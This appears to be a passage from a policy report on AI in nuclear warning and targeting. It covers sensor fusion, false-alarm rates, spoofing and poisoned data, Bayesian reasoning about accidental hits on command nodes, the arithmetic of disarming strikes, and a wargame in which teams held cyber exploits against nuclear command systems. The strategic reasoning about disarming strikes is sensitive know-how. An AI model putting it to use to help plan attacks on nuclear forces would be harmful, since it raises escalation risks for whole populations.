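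A conventional attack on shared nodes would be harder to piece together than a missile launch, because different commands would see different parts of it. Under the instruction, NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, regional commanders assess attacks on forces in their areas, and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, assesses attacks on satellites. The head of Cyber Command reports cyber attacks on the military to the President, according to *What is NORAD’s Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*. If an enemy bombed a radar in Britain, jammed a satellite and hacked a relay on the same night, three commands might therefore each report a limited attack, and somebody would have to decide whether the attacks belonged to one campaign.

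### What AI could add

Combining such reports is an obvious job for AI, and the military already does some of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes NORAD's Pathfinder software, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that once fed separate systems. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for more ambitious software, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). It would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports, then issue alerts with confidence scores. Bidders must show that it detects, characterises and attributes events faster and more accurately than existing systems. It is meant for space and missile threats, but similar software could link reports of a bombed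 radar and a hacked relay.

More data can also make the judgement harder. Hays points out that the main warning satellites have passed a strict certification process for nuclear use, while many newer and cheaper sensors have not. A program that combines their data has to weight each source, and a general reading its single confidence score may not know what weights it used.

AI may be most useful for telling a malfunction from an attack. Military equipment often fails in peacetime. Hayes notes that at Strategic Command's old headquarters, ageing fans caught fire about once a month until 2010, and burst water pipes disrupted operations twice in two months. In a war, staff could easily blame the enemy for a similar failure. Agahi suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could recognise the unusual readings of a faulty sensor. She also cites software that Northrop Grumman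 was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude.

The victim has much better data for this task than an attacker has for mapping an enemy network. It knows where its own equipment is, what each part does and how it has failed before. It can also test the software by switching off a radar.

Tracing a cyber intrusion is harder, but AI could help there too. Software could compare the intruder's code, servers and working hours with those in earlier cases, and check whether the code can only copy files or can also shut a system down. That could correct one of the errors Acton described, where a victim mistakes spying software for a weapon. The comparison with earlier cases would be less reliable against a false flag, since a skilled third party would copy the habits investigators look for. Hays reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research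 agency, is developing software agents to defend military networks.

The last possible benefit is time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that faster analysis could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. Hays agrees that clearer warning data could allow longer discussions among more people. This matters greatly when missiles are in the air, but when an enemy has bombed a radar and launched nothing else, leaders face no fixed deadline and could wait until morning if they felt safe enough. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Saving a few minutes would help little if a government needs two days to find out whether its backup links still work.

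### How far adoption has gone

Nuclear warning has used automation for decades. Mishra and Reiner write that existing systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its path, and that people check the result. In 2025 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and that a person would remain involved in every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. American military leaders also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

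Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues, however, had already concluded from official statements, and from AI companies' work with the national nuclear laboratories, that integration was probably under way.

Both can be right if AI is entering the systems that inform the conference call but staying out of the decision itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, expects this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he calls AI's spread into neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems all but certain, and warns that leaders may not know it is shaping what they see. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle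 Williams wants independent safety reviews to cover AI that could influence how leaders interpret warnings and assess an enemy's intentions, because keeping a person in charge means less if that person depends on software to know what is happening.

### False alarms and spoofing

Messmer's main objection is that nuclear crises are too rare for a model to learn much from them, which is also CNA's warning about a red-line tool. That rarity also means most alarms would be false. If one launch in 100,000 were part of a nuclear attack, and software wrongly flagged one harmless launch in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

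A war would create more chances for error. Hayes writes that staff at the main satellite warning base see between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, whereas in recent wars hundreds may fly in a day. Software that misjudged one launch in 1,000 would make a mistake about every 100 shifts at ten launches a shift, but about every two days at 500 launches a day. Regional warning networks also accept more false reports in return for speed, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. In peacetime their operators must take two separate actions to release a warning, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. Hayes fears that an error in a regional war could now spread quickly through a centralised warning system.

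AI could also weaken the protection that comes from using two kinds of sensor. Suppose satellites and radars each produce a false alarm on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same night about once in 2,700 years. If a single program interprets both sets of data, and a flaw makes it wrongly detect an attack in both on one night in 10,000, these double false alarms would occur about once every 27 years. Keeping the two analyses separate until people compare them would preserve most of the protection but take longer.

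In the best-known false alarm, a person caught a computer's error partly by considering what an attacker would be trying to achieve. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no better sensor data than the computer, but he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He treated the alert as false, and sunlight and clouds turned out to have caused it. The same reasoning would be less reassuring today, when planners on several sides think seriously about small nuclear strikes.

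Enemies can deliberately cause false readings. Hays lists poisoned training data and manipulated sensor feeds as dangers. Shanahan adds faked video of political or military leaders and disinformation designed to distort the signs analysts watch for. Cortino and Murphy report that the American nuclear command system must be able to withstand deception that uses AI, but that its move towards internet-like networks makes this harder.

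Spoofing can reduce the value of reassuring data as well as alarming data. An attacker that wants to avoid nuclear war would like the victim to stay calm, but so would an attacker preparing to destroy the victim's missiles. A victim that suspects tampering will therefore find it hard to trust screens that show everything working.

Shanahan worries more broadly about false confidence, which automation bias makes worse. Software might give a score of 95 per cent to the judgement that a conventional cruise missile hit the radar. By the time that figure reaches a president, he or she could easily take it as near-certainty about the enemy's plans. John Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists "clear, unambiguous" characterisation of an attack as part of the first function of nuclear command. Hayes replies that information in a crisis is usually degraded,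 and that designing a system on the assumption that it will be unambiguous is often misleading, "if not delusional".

### Effects and intentions

Even perfect sensors could show only that a conventional missile fired from a particular ship destroyed a particular radar, not what the ship's government planned to do next. In the misinterpreted warning scenario, officials in Washington correctly assess the damage but misjudge what will follow. In the damage-limitation window, better characterisation of the attack would not help, because American leaders already read China's intentions correctly.

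Agahi argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a real threat. This problem is partly temporary, since current models can read speeches, doctrine and diplomatic cables faster than any analyst. A more lasting problem is that the attacker may be hiding its intentions or may not have decided what to do. An American president with no plan to attack China's missiles could order an attack on them days later.

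Still, damage is evidence of the attacker's intentions, and the victim is well placed to interpret it because it knows which of its own nodes matter. In the earlier network of 200 nodes, 60 random strikes would hit about six of the 20 nuclear-relevant ones. If 18 of the 20 were hit, it would be very hard to believe that this was an accident, whereas zero or one would suggest that the attacker was trying to avoid them. Software could update the count as damage reports arrived and compare it with what different kinds of campaign would produce. This would help most when the count was extreme. After a single hit, the victim's judgment would depend on how many mistakes it expects the attacker to make.

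### What one hit would mean

An invented example shows how much this matters. Before any strikes, the victim thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has begun a disarming campaign against its nuclear forces. Otherwise the campaign is conventional. A disarming campaign would certainly hit at least one nuclear-relevant node, while a conventional one might hit one by mistake. If *e* is the chance of such a mistake over the whole campaign, then after a hit

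P(disarming campaign) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × *e*)

Out of 1,000 such wars, 50 would be disarming campaigns. If 60 per cent of the 950 conventional campaigns hit a nuclear-relevant node by mistake, there would be 570 mistaken hits and 50 deliberate ones. A side that is hit should therefore put the chance of a disarming campaign at 50 in 620, or about 8 per cent.

| Conventional campaigns that hit a nuclear-relevant node | Wars with a hit, out of 1,000 | Estimate after a hit |
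|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 60% | 620 | 8% |
| 5% | about 98 | 51% |

If every conventional campaign makes this mistake, the victim learns nothing from a hit about what the campaign is for. If only one in 20 does, a hit makes a disarming campaign slightly more likely than not. A better map therefore makes accidental hits rarer, but it also gives the victim more reason to see any hit as part of a disarming campaign.

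A better map could increase the number of false alarms. Suppose leaders take dangerous steps only when they think a disarming campaign is at least 30 per cent likely. If the attacker makes a mistaken hit in 60 per cent of conventional campaigns, such a hit would not raise their estimate to 30 per cent. If that rate falls to 12 per cent, every mistaken hit would, so 12 conventional campaigns in 100 would cause a false alarm. At a rate of 1 per cent, only one in 100 would. On these assumptions, a moderately good map causes more false alarms than either a poor one or an excellent one.

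Real leaders do not calculate like this, and the example leaves out the physical damage. Strikes based on a poor map destroy more nuclear-relevant nodes, which may frighten the victim whatever it thinks of the attacker's motives. Several hits would also give the victim more evidence than a single hit. With the earlier map, which had a recall of 90 per cent, the chance of at least one mistaken hit was 60 per cent and the chance of two or more was 13 per cent. If a disarming campaign were certain to hit at least two such nodes, the victim's estimate of the chance that it faced one would rise from 8 per cent after the first hit to about 29 per cent after the second.

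The worst case is an attacker whose map is poorer than the victim believes. Suppose the victim thinks 5 per cent of conventional campaigns make a mistake, when the true figure is 60 per cent. Most conventional campaigns will then produce a hit, and each time the victim will think a disarming campaign more likely than not. Similarly, the American reputation for precision made it hard to believe that the Belgrade embassy bombing was an accident. Governments and contractors that boast about AI targeting encourage the same overconfidence in precision, while publicity about failures such as Minab may make a future accident slightly easier to believe.

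### When no hit comes

Optimists can reply that an accurate attacker will usually hit no nuclear-relevant node, and that the victim's leaders will notice. A disarming campaign would certainly hit such a node, so if none were hit, the victim could rule out that kind of campaign. In the example, an attacker that hits one by mistake in 5 per cent of conventional campaigns would give this reassurance in about 900 of the 1,000 wars, compared with only 380 for an attacker that does so in 60 per cent.

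The reply is right about the arithmetic. Across all 1,000 wars, the victim's average estimate stays at 5 per cent, so any extra alarm after hits is exactly balanced by extra reassurance in the other wars. But the alarm and the reassurance may have very different consequences. Leaders who see a 5 per cent chance of an attack on their missiles probably won't launch anything, so lowering the figure to zero changes little. Raising it to 51 per cent could lead them to disperse missiles, issue threats or worse.

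The victim also gains reassurance slowly, since a patient attacker might leave nuclear nodes alone until the last moment. If half of all disarming campaigns spare them for the first week, seeing the accurate attacker spare them for a week lowers the estimated chance of a disarming campaign only from 5 to about 2.7 per cent. The victim must also know that its nodes are intact. Saltini and colleagues describe automated systems that continuously track the readiness of American nuclear forces, and similar tools for command links could help by showing leaders what still worked.

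### Can an attacker communicate restraint?

An attacker could try to explain what its attack is for, but Hayes doubts that the two sides would understand each other well, because many terms in the American warning instruction are unknown even to the public, let alone to foreign militaries. The United States and its nuclear-armed adversaries share no vocabulary for early warning. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states show one another their procedures, and Messmer wants them to hold talks that include the role of AI in their nuclear systems. Either step would be much easier before a war. A Chinese officer who knew what an American commander meant by an attack on "sensors" would have less to guess.

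A shared vocabulary would not make a message believable. Suppose a hit has raised the victim's estimated probability of a disarming attack to 51 per cent, and the attacker then says the hit was an accident. If 90 per cent of conventional attackers would say so, and 80 per cent of attackers trying to disarm the victim would falsely say the same, the estimate falls only to 48 per cent.

An action that would spoil a disarming campaign is more convincing. The attacker might stop all flights near the victim's missile bases for two days, giving mobile launchers time to scatter. If 90 per cent of conventional attackers would agree to this but only 10 per cent of disarming ones would, the estimated chance that the attack is meant to disarm falls to about 10 per cent. Few commanders would want to stop these flights for two days in the middle of an air campaign, though, and their reluctance is part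 of what would make the signal credible.

A promise to spare China's nuclear command system can backfire. If Washington announces that it has an excellent map of the system and will not strike it, Beijing will expect fewer mistakes and be more likely to see the first hit as deliberate. It would be safer for Washington to say that it will try to avoid the system but expects to make some errors. That would be awkward for a government to admit, and Beijing might suspect Washington of preparing an excuse for a deliberate strike.

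Any wartime message would also need a channel that both sides trusted. If leaders expect fakes of the kind Shanahan describes, even a genuine video of an American president promising restraint might persuade nobody. Authenticated lines between governments, tested in peacetime, would be more useful for this purpose than better software for reading the enemy's intentions.

### Do both sides need good tools?

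An accurate map of nuclear links in the attacker's hands can help even a victim with poor warning tools, because the surviving links keep working whether or not the victim understands why the attacker spared them. But leaders who can't check those links may panic anyway. Good warning tools help less when the attacker's map is poor. They can rule out malfunctions and stop rumours, but they will also correctly show that the enemy is destroying nuclear-relevant nodes. For the full benefit, the attacker must avoid those nodes, and the victim must be able to see this and have a realistic idea of how often the attacker errs. Software can help with the first two conditions, but the attacker would find it hard to prove how good its map was without revealing which nodes it had found.

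Most of the public evidence concerns American tools, which could help the United States avoid misreading an attack on its satellites. They would not help Chinese or Russian leaders, whose fears drive crisis instability. Saltini and colleagues note that China has less old equipment to replace than the United States and could adopt new technology quickly. India and Pakistan rely on fewer command sites, located close to their capitals, which raises concern about single points of failure.

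The attacker's operations would also damage the tools the victim needs to judge the attack. The officials who reviewed American nuclear policy in 1973 wanted to spare the enemy's surveillance systems, but a conventional air campaign usually begins by destroying or jamming them. An American commander who cuts the data links from China's coastal radars protects American bombers, but may also leave China's leaders unable to see that the bombers are heading home.

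## Could the same map make a deliberate disarming strike easier?

In the hypothetical network of 200 nodes, the attacker's classifier flagged 36 nodes, including 18 of the 20 that served nuclear forces. A commander could use that list either to avoid the nuclear command system or to attack it. Bombing all 36 flagged nodes would destroy 18 of the 20 nuclear nodes, whereas bombing 36 nodes at random would destroy only three or four.

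The network's owner can't verify which of these the attacker intends. The map is a file that its holder can copy, hide and put to a new use with one order, so satellites can't monitor it as they can missile silos. Restricting access would achieve little. If planners could only ask a program whether a proposed target was on the protected list, they could still get the whole list with 200 questions. Even if the attacker's intentions were good, they could change with a new president or a setback in the war, and the file would still exist.

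How afraid the owner should be depends on what else a disarming strike needs, and on how much of that the attacker already has.

### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known recent argument that disarming strikes are getting easier in a 2017 journal article. Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways states protect nuclear weapons: putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers, moving and hiding them, and building a lot of them. Lieber and Press think all three now work less well.

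Improved accuracy has made hardened silos easier to destroy. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying one in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would have survived in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. With two of the 2017 warheads per silo, about two silos would have survived, assuming the warheads failed independently of each other.

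Better sensors make it harder to protect nuclear weapons by hiding them. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, according to Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers and special forces claimed about 20 more, but the official survey couldn't confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles. Lieber and Press argue that an American commander would do much better today because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors can watch for longer and pass on what they detect faster. The largest arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so an attacker has fewer targets to destroy.

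They conclude that further nuclear arms cuts could be dangerous, because cuts would make a disarming strike easier while the conventional weapons and sensors that could support one keep improving. They also expect the United States to keep improving those tools whether or not it wants to disarm anybody, since it needs them for conventional wars. A map meant to prevent escalation would therefore add to a large set of U.S. capabilities that already worry rivals.

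Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND were among the first to ask, in 2018, what AI would add. Johnson (2021) applies the security dilemma here, arguing that a nuclear-armed state may see even conventional weapons built for defence as a threat to its nuclear forces. In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the danger depends on which tasks people still do, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

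In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that the most important question about AI's effect on global security is whether it could undermine nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a first strike feasible. His longer and openly speculative version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a scenario in the mid-2030s in which AI makes military research and production so cheap that one country can afford satellites to track launchers, more accurate warheads, and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survive the strike.

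Somebody would still have to build, launch and test those interceptors, however good the software becomes. Pimpale accepts that the speed of experiments eventually limits the speed of research.

### One hundred launchers

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, since even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage, as Loss notes. Imagine a country with 100 missile launchers, each carrying one warhead. If the attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, then

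expected survivors = 100 × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*¹⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even an attacker that destroys 95 of 100 launchers will almost certainly face retaliation. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, its miss rate can be no higher than about one launcher in 950.

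AI can supply only part of that performance. To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker must find it, track it, deliver a weapon to the right place and have the weapon work. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys about 96 per cent of launchers and has a 2 per cent chance of destroying them all. If AI made finding and tracking perfect, that chance would rise only to 13 per cent, because the weapons would still sometimes miss or fail.

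Real failures would be correlated. One unexpected type of camouflage might hide 30 launchers at once, and one software fault might ruin the whole strike. At the extreme, an average of 95 per cent could mean a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 5 per cent chance of destroying nothing. Those odds are far better for the attacker than the table suggests, but the attacker's leaders would have trouble knowing they had them, because they could not rehearse the strike against the real enemy.

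Missile defence also reduces the number of missiles a disarming strike must destroy. Pimpale puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If five missiles survived and the defenders fired eight interceptors at each, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five, again assuming independent failures. But if each missile released four convincing decoys, the defenders would face 25 objects, and their chance of stopping all five real warheads would fall to about one in five. With 20 surviving missiles and no decoys, about four would get through.

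Loss warns that if leaders believe an enemy nuclear attack is imminent, a "good enough" capability may tempt them to strike first to limit the damage. Suppose the enemy has 100 missiles and a first strike would destroy 95, leaving five that will certainly arrive. If leaders wait, there is a probability *q* that all 100 will arrive, or 100 × *q* missiles on average. By this crude count, striking first looks better once *q* is above 5 per cent. A strike that would be irrational in peacetime could therefore look prudent to a frightened president in the middle of a war. This is the reasoning behind Acton's damage-limitation window, and any tool that improves the strike lowers the perceived probability of attack at which leaders might strike first.

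Kallenborn also argues that AI could be dangerous without tracking every launcher every day, because an attacker could wait until it knew where nearly all of them were. Neither side would know for certain whether the other had reached that point.

### Trucks, submarines and bombers

Mobile missiles are hard to destroy even after they are found. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a Texas National Security Review roundtable, explains that an attacker must track launchers across a whole country at once, send their positions to its forces and hit them before they move. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if a missile took that long to arrive, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres. If one warhead destroyed trucks within three kilometres, covering that area would take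 about 20 warheads, or 2,000 for a force of 100 launchers. Roads would narrow the search, and a weapon that received new coordinates in flight could largely make up for the truck's movement, but the attacker would then need its sensors and communications to keep working throughout the strike.

Small countries have less room to hide mobile launchers. In Lieber and Press's North Korean example, 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on up to 50 passes a day, and eight drones could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously. Loss objects that they counted a launcher as at risk once a sensor had captured it, although analysts or software must still recognise it among thousands of trucks. If software recognised 90 per cent of the launchers on the roads the drones watched, the attacker would find about 87 per cent of all launchers and miss about four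 out of 30.

Submarines are the usual reason for confidence in second-strike capability. The roundtable article argues that AI is unlikely to make them easy to find, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and monitoring even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take very many sensors. Finding submarines would depend as much on better batteries and smaller electronics as on better software.

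The protection varies between countries, though. China keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, and they are far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters from which their missiles couldn't reach most of the United States. China therefore depends heavily on its land-based missiles and has more reason than the United States to worry about an attacker who can find missile trucks. Submarines have also failed to stay hidden before. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, Lieber and Press write.

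Navies keep submarines in service for decades, so a technology that arrives early could do lasting harm. OpenAI published a thought experiment based on the assumption that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. In that scenario, ten years of research would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed.

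Bombers are the easiest of the three to attack on the ground. AI seems to have contributed little to Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bombers. The bases were well known, and by Ukraine's account AI guidance was only a backup for drones that lost their signal. Such guidance would matter more against heavy radio jamming. Kallenborn argued in 2019 that autonomy would let attackers use cheap drones in large enough numbers to overwhelm defences, and the Ukrainian operation is a modest early example. Ukraine did not have to find a hidden launcher or destroy everything at once.

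Defenders can also add targets. If a country with 100 launchers built 300 convincing decoys, an attacker with 200 weapons and no way to tell them apart would expect to destroy only 50 real launchers. Adding real launchers helps too. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 but only a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300. Pimpale replies that an attacker with much better AI could defeat new countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them. That may be true, but only a few of the defender's launchers would need to escape.

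His most feasible version of the strike avoids much of this difficulty by coming without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders might need more than 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. A conventional war would give both countries strong reason to send the launchers out, so a disarming strike on them is hardest when an attacker most needs a map for restraint.

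### What the two uses need

Restraint and disarmament call for overlapping but different knowledge.

| | Sparing nuclear forces | Disarming the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| What a node does | Essential, especially for shared nodes | Essential for the command system, but obvious for most missile silos |
| Where things are | Old positions will do for fixed sites | Current positions of every mobile weapon |
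| Success needed | Each extra node spared helps | Nearly every weapon destroyed or disabled |
| Result of missing a node or weapon | An accidental attack on it | Possible nuclear retaliation |
| Result of a false flag | A lost conventional target | A wasted weapon |

A mediocre map is therefore more useful to a restrained attacker than to one attempting a disarming strike. In the earlier example, a recall of 90 per cent cut the expected number of accidental hits on nuclear-relevant nodes from 6 to 0.7. With the same recall, an attacker trying to destroy 100 launchers would miss ten of them even if every weapon worked perfectly. If AI produces useful but imperfect maps, it is reasonable to argue that they would prevent many mistakes before they made a disarming strike practical.

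That defence works much better for a map of launchers than for a map of the nuclear command system, which has far fewer targets, most of which don't move. This debate is about the command-system map, because a map of launchers would be of little help to a restrained commander choosing which radio relay to spare.

### Going after the command system

*NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press 2019) estimates that even the United States, with its many backups, probably has only a few dozen critical nuclear command nodes. Attacking American delivery systems would mean hitting about 500 targets, mostly individual silos, as well as dealing with submarines at sea. If each attack had a 99 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 70 per cent chance of destroying every node in a 36-node command system, but only about a 0.7 per cent chance of destroying all 500 delivery targets.

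Destroying the command system would leave the missiles intact, so it wouldn't disarm a country by itself. But Press explains that strikes that slow down warning, decisions or orders can give other weapons time to destroy the launchers, and he thinks real war plans probably rely heavily on this.

A good map of command nodes could compensate for a poor map of launchers by giving the attacker more time to find them. For example, an attacker might know where 80 of 100 launchers are, destroy them in its first salvo, and then find and destroy half of the remaining launchers every hour. If the survivors receive launch orders immediately, they fire 20 missiles. If the attacker has silenced the command system for five hours, the expected number of surviving launchers falls to 0.6, and there is about an even chance that none is left.

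The plan could fail in several ways. The earlier examples suggest that the attacker would probably miss a backup transmitter. Mobile command posts and aircraft can also take over, although Press thinks those of poorer states may be especially vulnerable. Cutting off communications could even trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Most accounts of Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system, say it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but an attacker would have to be very sure that its target had no similar system.

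The defender may also become afraid well before the attacker has done enough damage to prevent retaliation. Firing everything at a list of cities demands little of a command system. Press writes that Pakistan, North Korea and Russia want to be able to use a few nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war they are losing, which would require them to follow the battle, know which of their weapons survive, issue new plans and then negotiate. Mild damage to the command system could take away this option while leaving their ability to retaliate intact. He thinks it would be surprising if a major conventional war in Korea stayed non-nuclear. He considers the danger less serious in the Baltic and even lower in a US-Chinese war, though still worth studying.

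Mixing nuclear and conventional communications gives a state some protection against a deliberate disarming strike. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that attackers have more incentive to strike a nuclear network deliberately when it is separate from conventional networks and depends on a few large hubs, because they can be more certain of what they are hitting and what will follow. If conventional forces share those hubs, the greater danger is inadvertent escalation. Separating the two, as David Logan advises China to do, would therefore reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation but might increase the risk of a deliberate strike.

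Schneider's safest design is a separate network with many small nodes and many paths between them. Destroying a few targets would not disable it, so a map of it would be much less useful for a disarming strike but just as useful for avoiding accidental strikes on it. It is also the most expensive and least efficient design.

### What players did with a way in

A wargame provides some experimental evidence of how people behave when they believe they can disable an enemy's nuclear command system. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results from 580 players in 115 teams, who played at the Naval War College, Stanford and other sites, including some in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

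Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The researchers randomly gave teams one of four starting positions. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably prevent a launch. Others learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them, and the rest had either both or neither. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and nobody played the enemy.

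In the first scenario, no team used nuclear weapons. About 40 per cent of teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28 per cent of teams without one. Results from the second scenario differed more.

| Team's position in the second scenario | Used the exploit | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and own vulnerability | 92% | 11% |
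| Own vulnerability only | – | 0% |
| Neither | – | 0% |

If the four groups were about the same size, nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits had made no difference, the chance of such a lopsided result would have been about one in 500 or lower. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to only about three teams.

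The exploit also encouraged other attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce plan in the second scenario, 20 planned a cyber attack on the command system, 19 combined one with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned no cyber attack. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyber attack was less escalatory than bombing because it was covert and the enemy might not know who was responsible.

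Players who knew that their own command system was vulnerable mostly became more cautious, which counts against the idea that a frightened government will rush to fire first. Among teams with only a vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work. This result is consistent with Kroenig and Massa's view.

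But some of these teams protected themselves by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, an accidental strike on a single important relay might start a nuclear war.

The exploit in the game was more effective than a real attacker could expect. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described it as extremely effective, and such an exploit would be unlikely to work unless the enemy's command system was highly centralised. A map would also give an attacker less than this exploit, since it identifies targets without disabling them. The players knew that no one would die, and they had no live opponent to surprise them. The finding that applies best to a map is that players tended to trust their own exploit and play down their vulnerability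 to the enemy's, even though the briefing described both in almost the same uncertain terms. A commander with an AI-built map showing precise percentages could easily do the same.

### How a fearful state might respond

A government that suspects its rival has such a map can protect its forces in several ways, most of which create new dangers. Its choice will depend on what it believes about the map. Loss thinks rivals' perceptions of American military AI may matter more than what the technology can do.

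The quickest response is to disperse the forces, which makes them much harder to destroy but can look like preparation for an attack, as in Acton's crisis-instability route. Press adds that dispersal works only if the scattered units can launch without the central leadership, because otherwise the attacker could paralyse them all by killing a few people. Giving units that ability raises the risk that somebody will launch without permission. If a government let 20 commanders fire on their own, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the risk of at least one wrongful launch would be about 2 per cent.

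Launch on warning means firing when sensors detect an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. It makes accurate enemy missiles less useful, since they would hit empty silos. It also makes leaders depend on their warning system when they have little time to check it. If a state had one convincing false alarm every ten years, and each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a launch, the risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 14 per cent. In testimony to the US Congress in April, Gebara (2026) described China as shifting towards this posture. A conventional strike on an early-warning radar would be far more dangerous against a state that had adopted launch on warning.

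A rival's AI-built map could push a vulnerable state towards automating its own response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states which trust their second-strike capability have little reason to take risks with AI in nuclear operations, while vulnerable ones, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more attractive.

Building more weapons takes longer but puts less pressure on leaders in a crisis. According to Gebara, China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos, which gives an attacker more to destroy. Outsiders don't know how much of this build-up is a response to American sensors and accuracy, and China may have other reasons for it. The United States may respond by building more weapons too.

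Many of these precautions would also make the map less useful for its original purpose of helping an attacker avoid nuclear forces. Dispersed launchers need mobile command posts and emergency radio links, which a map drawn in peacetime would not show. Commanders with authority to launch might work from ordinary barracks or a borrowed civilian office. The attacker would then have more places to avoid and know less about where they were.
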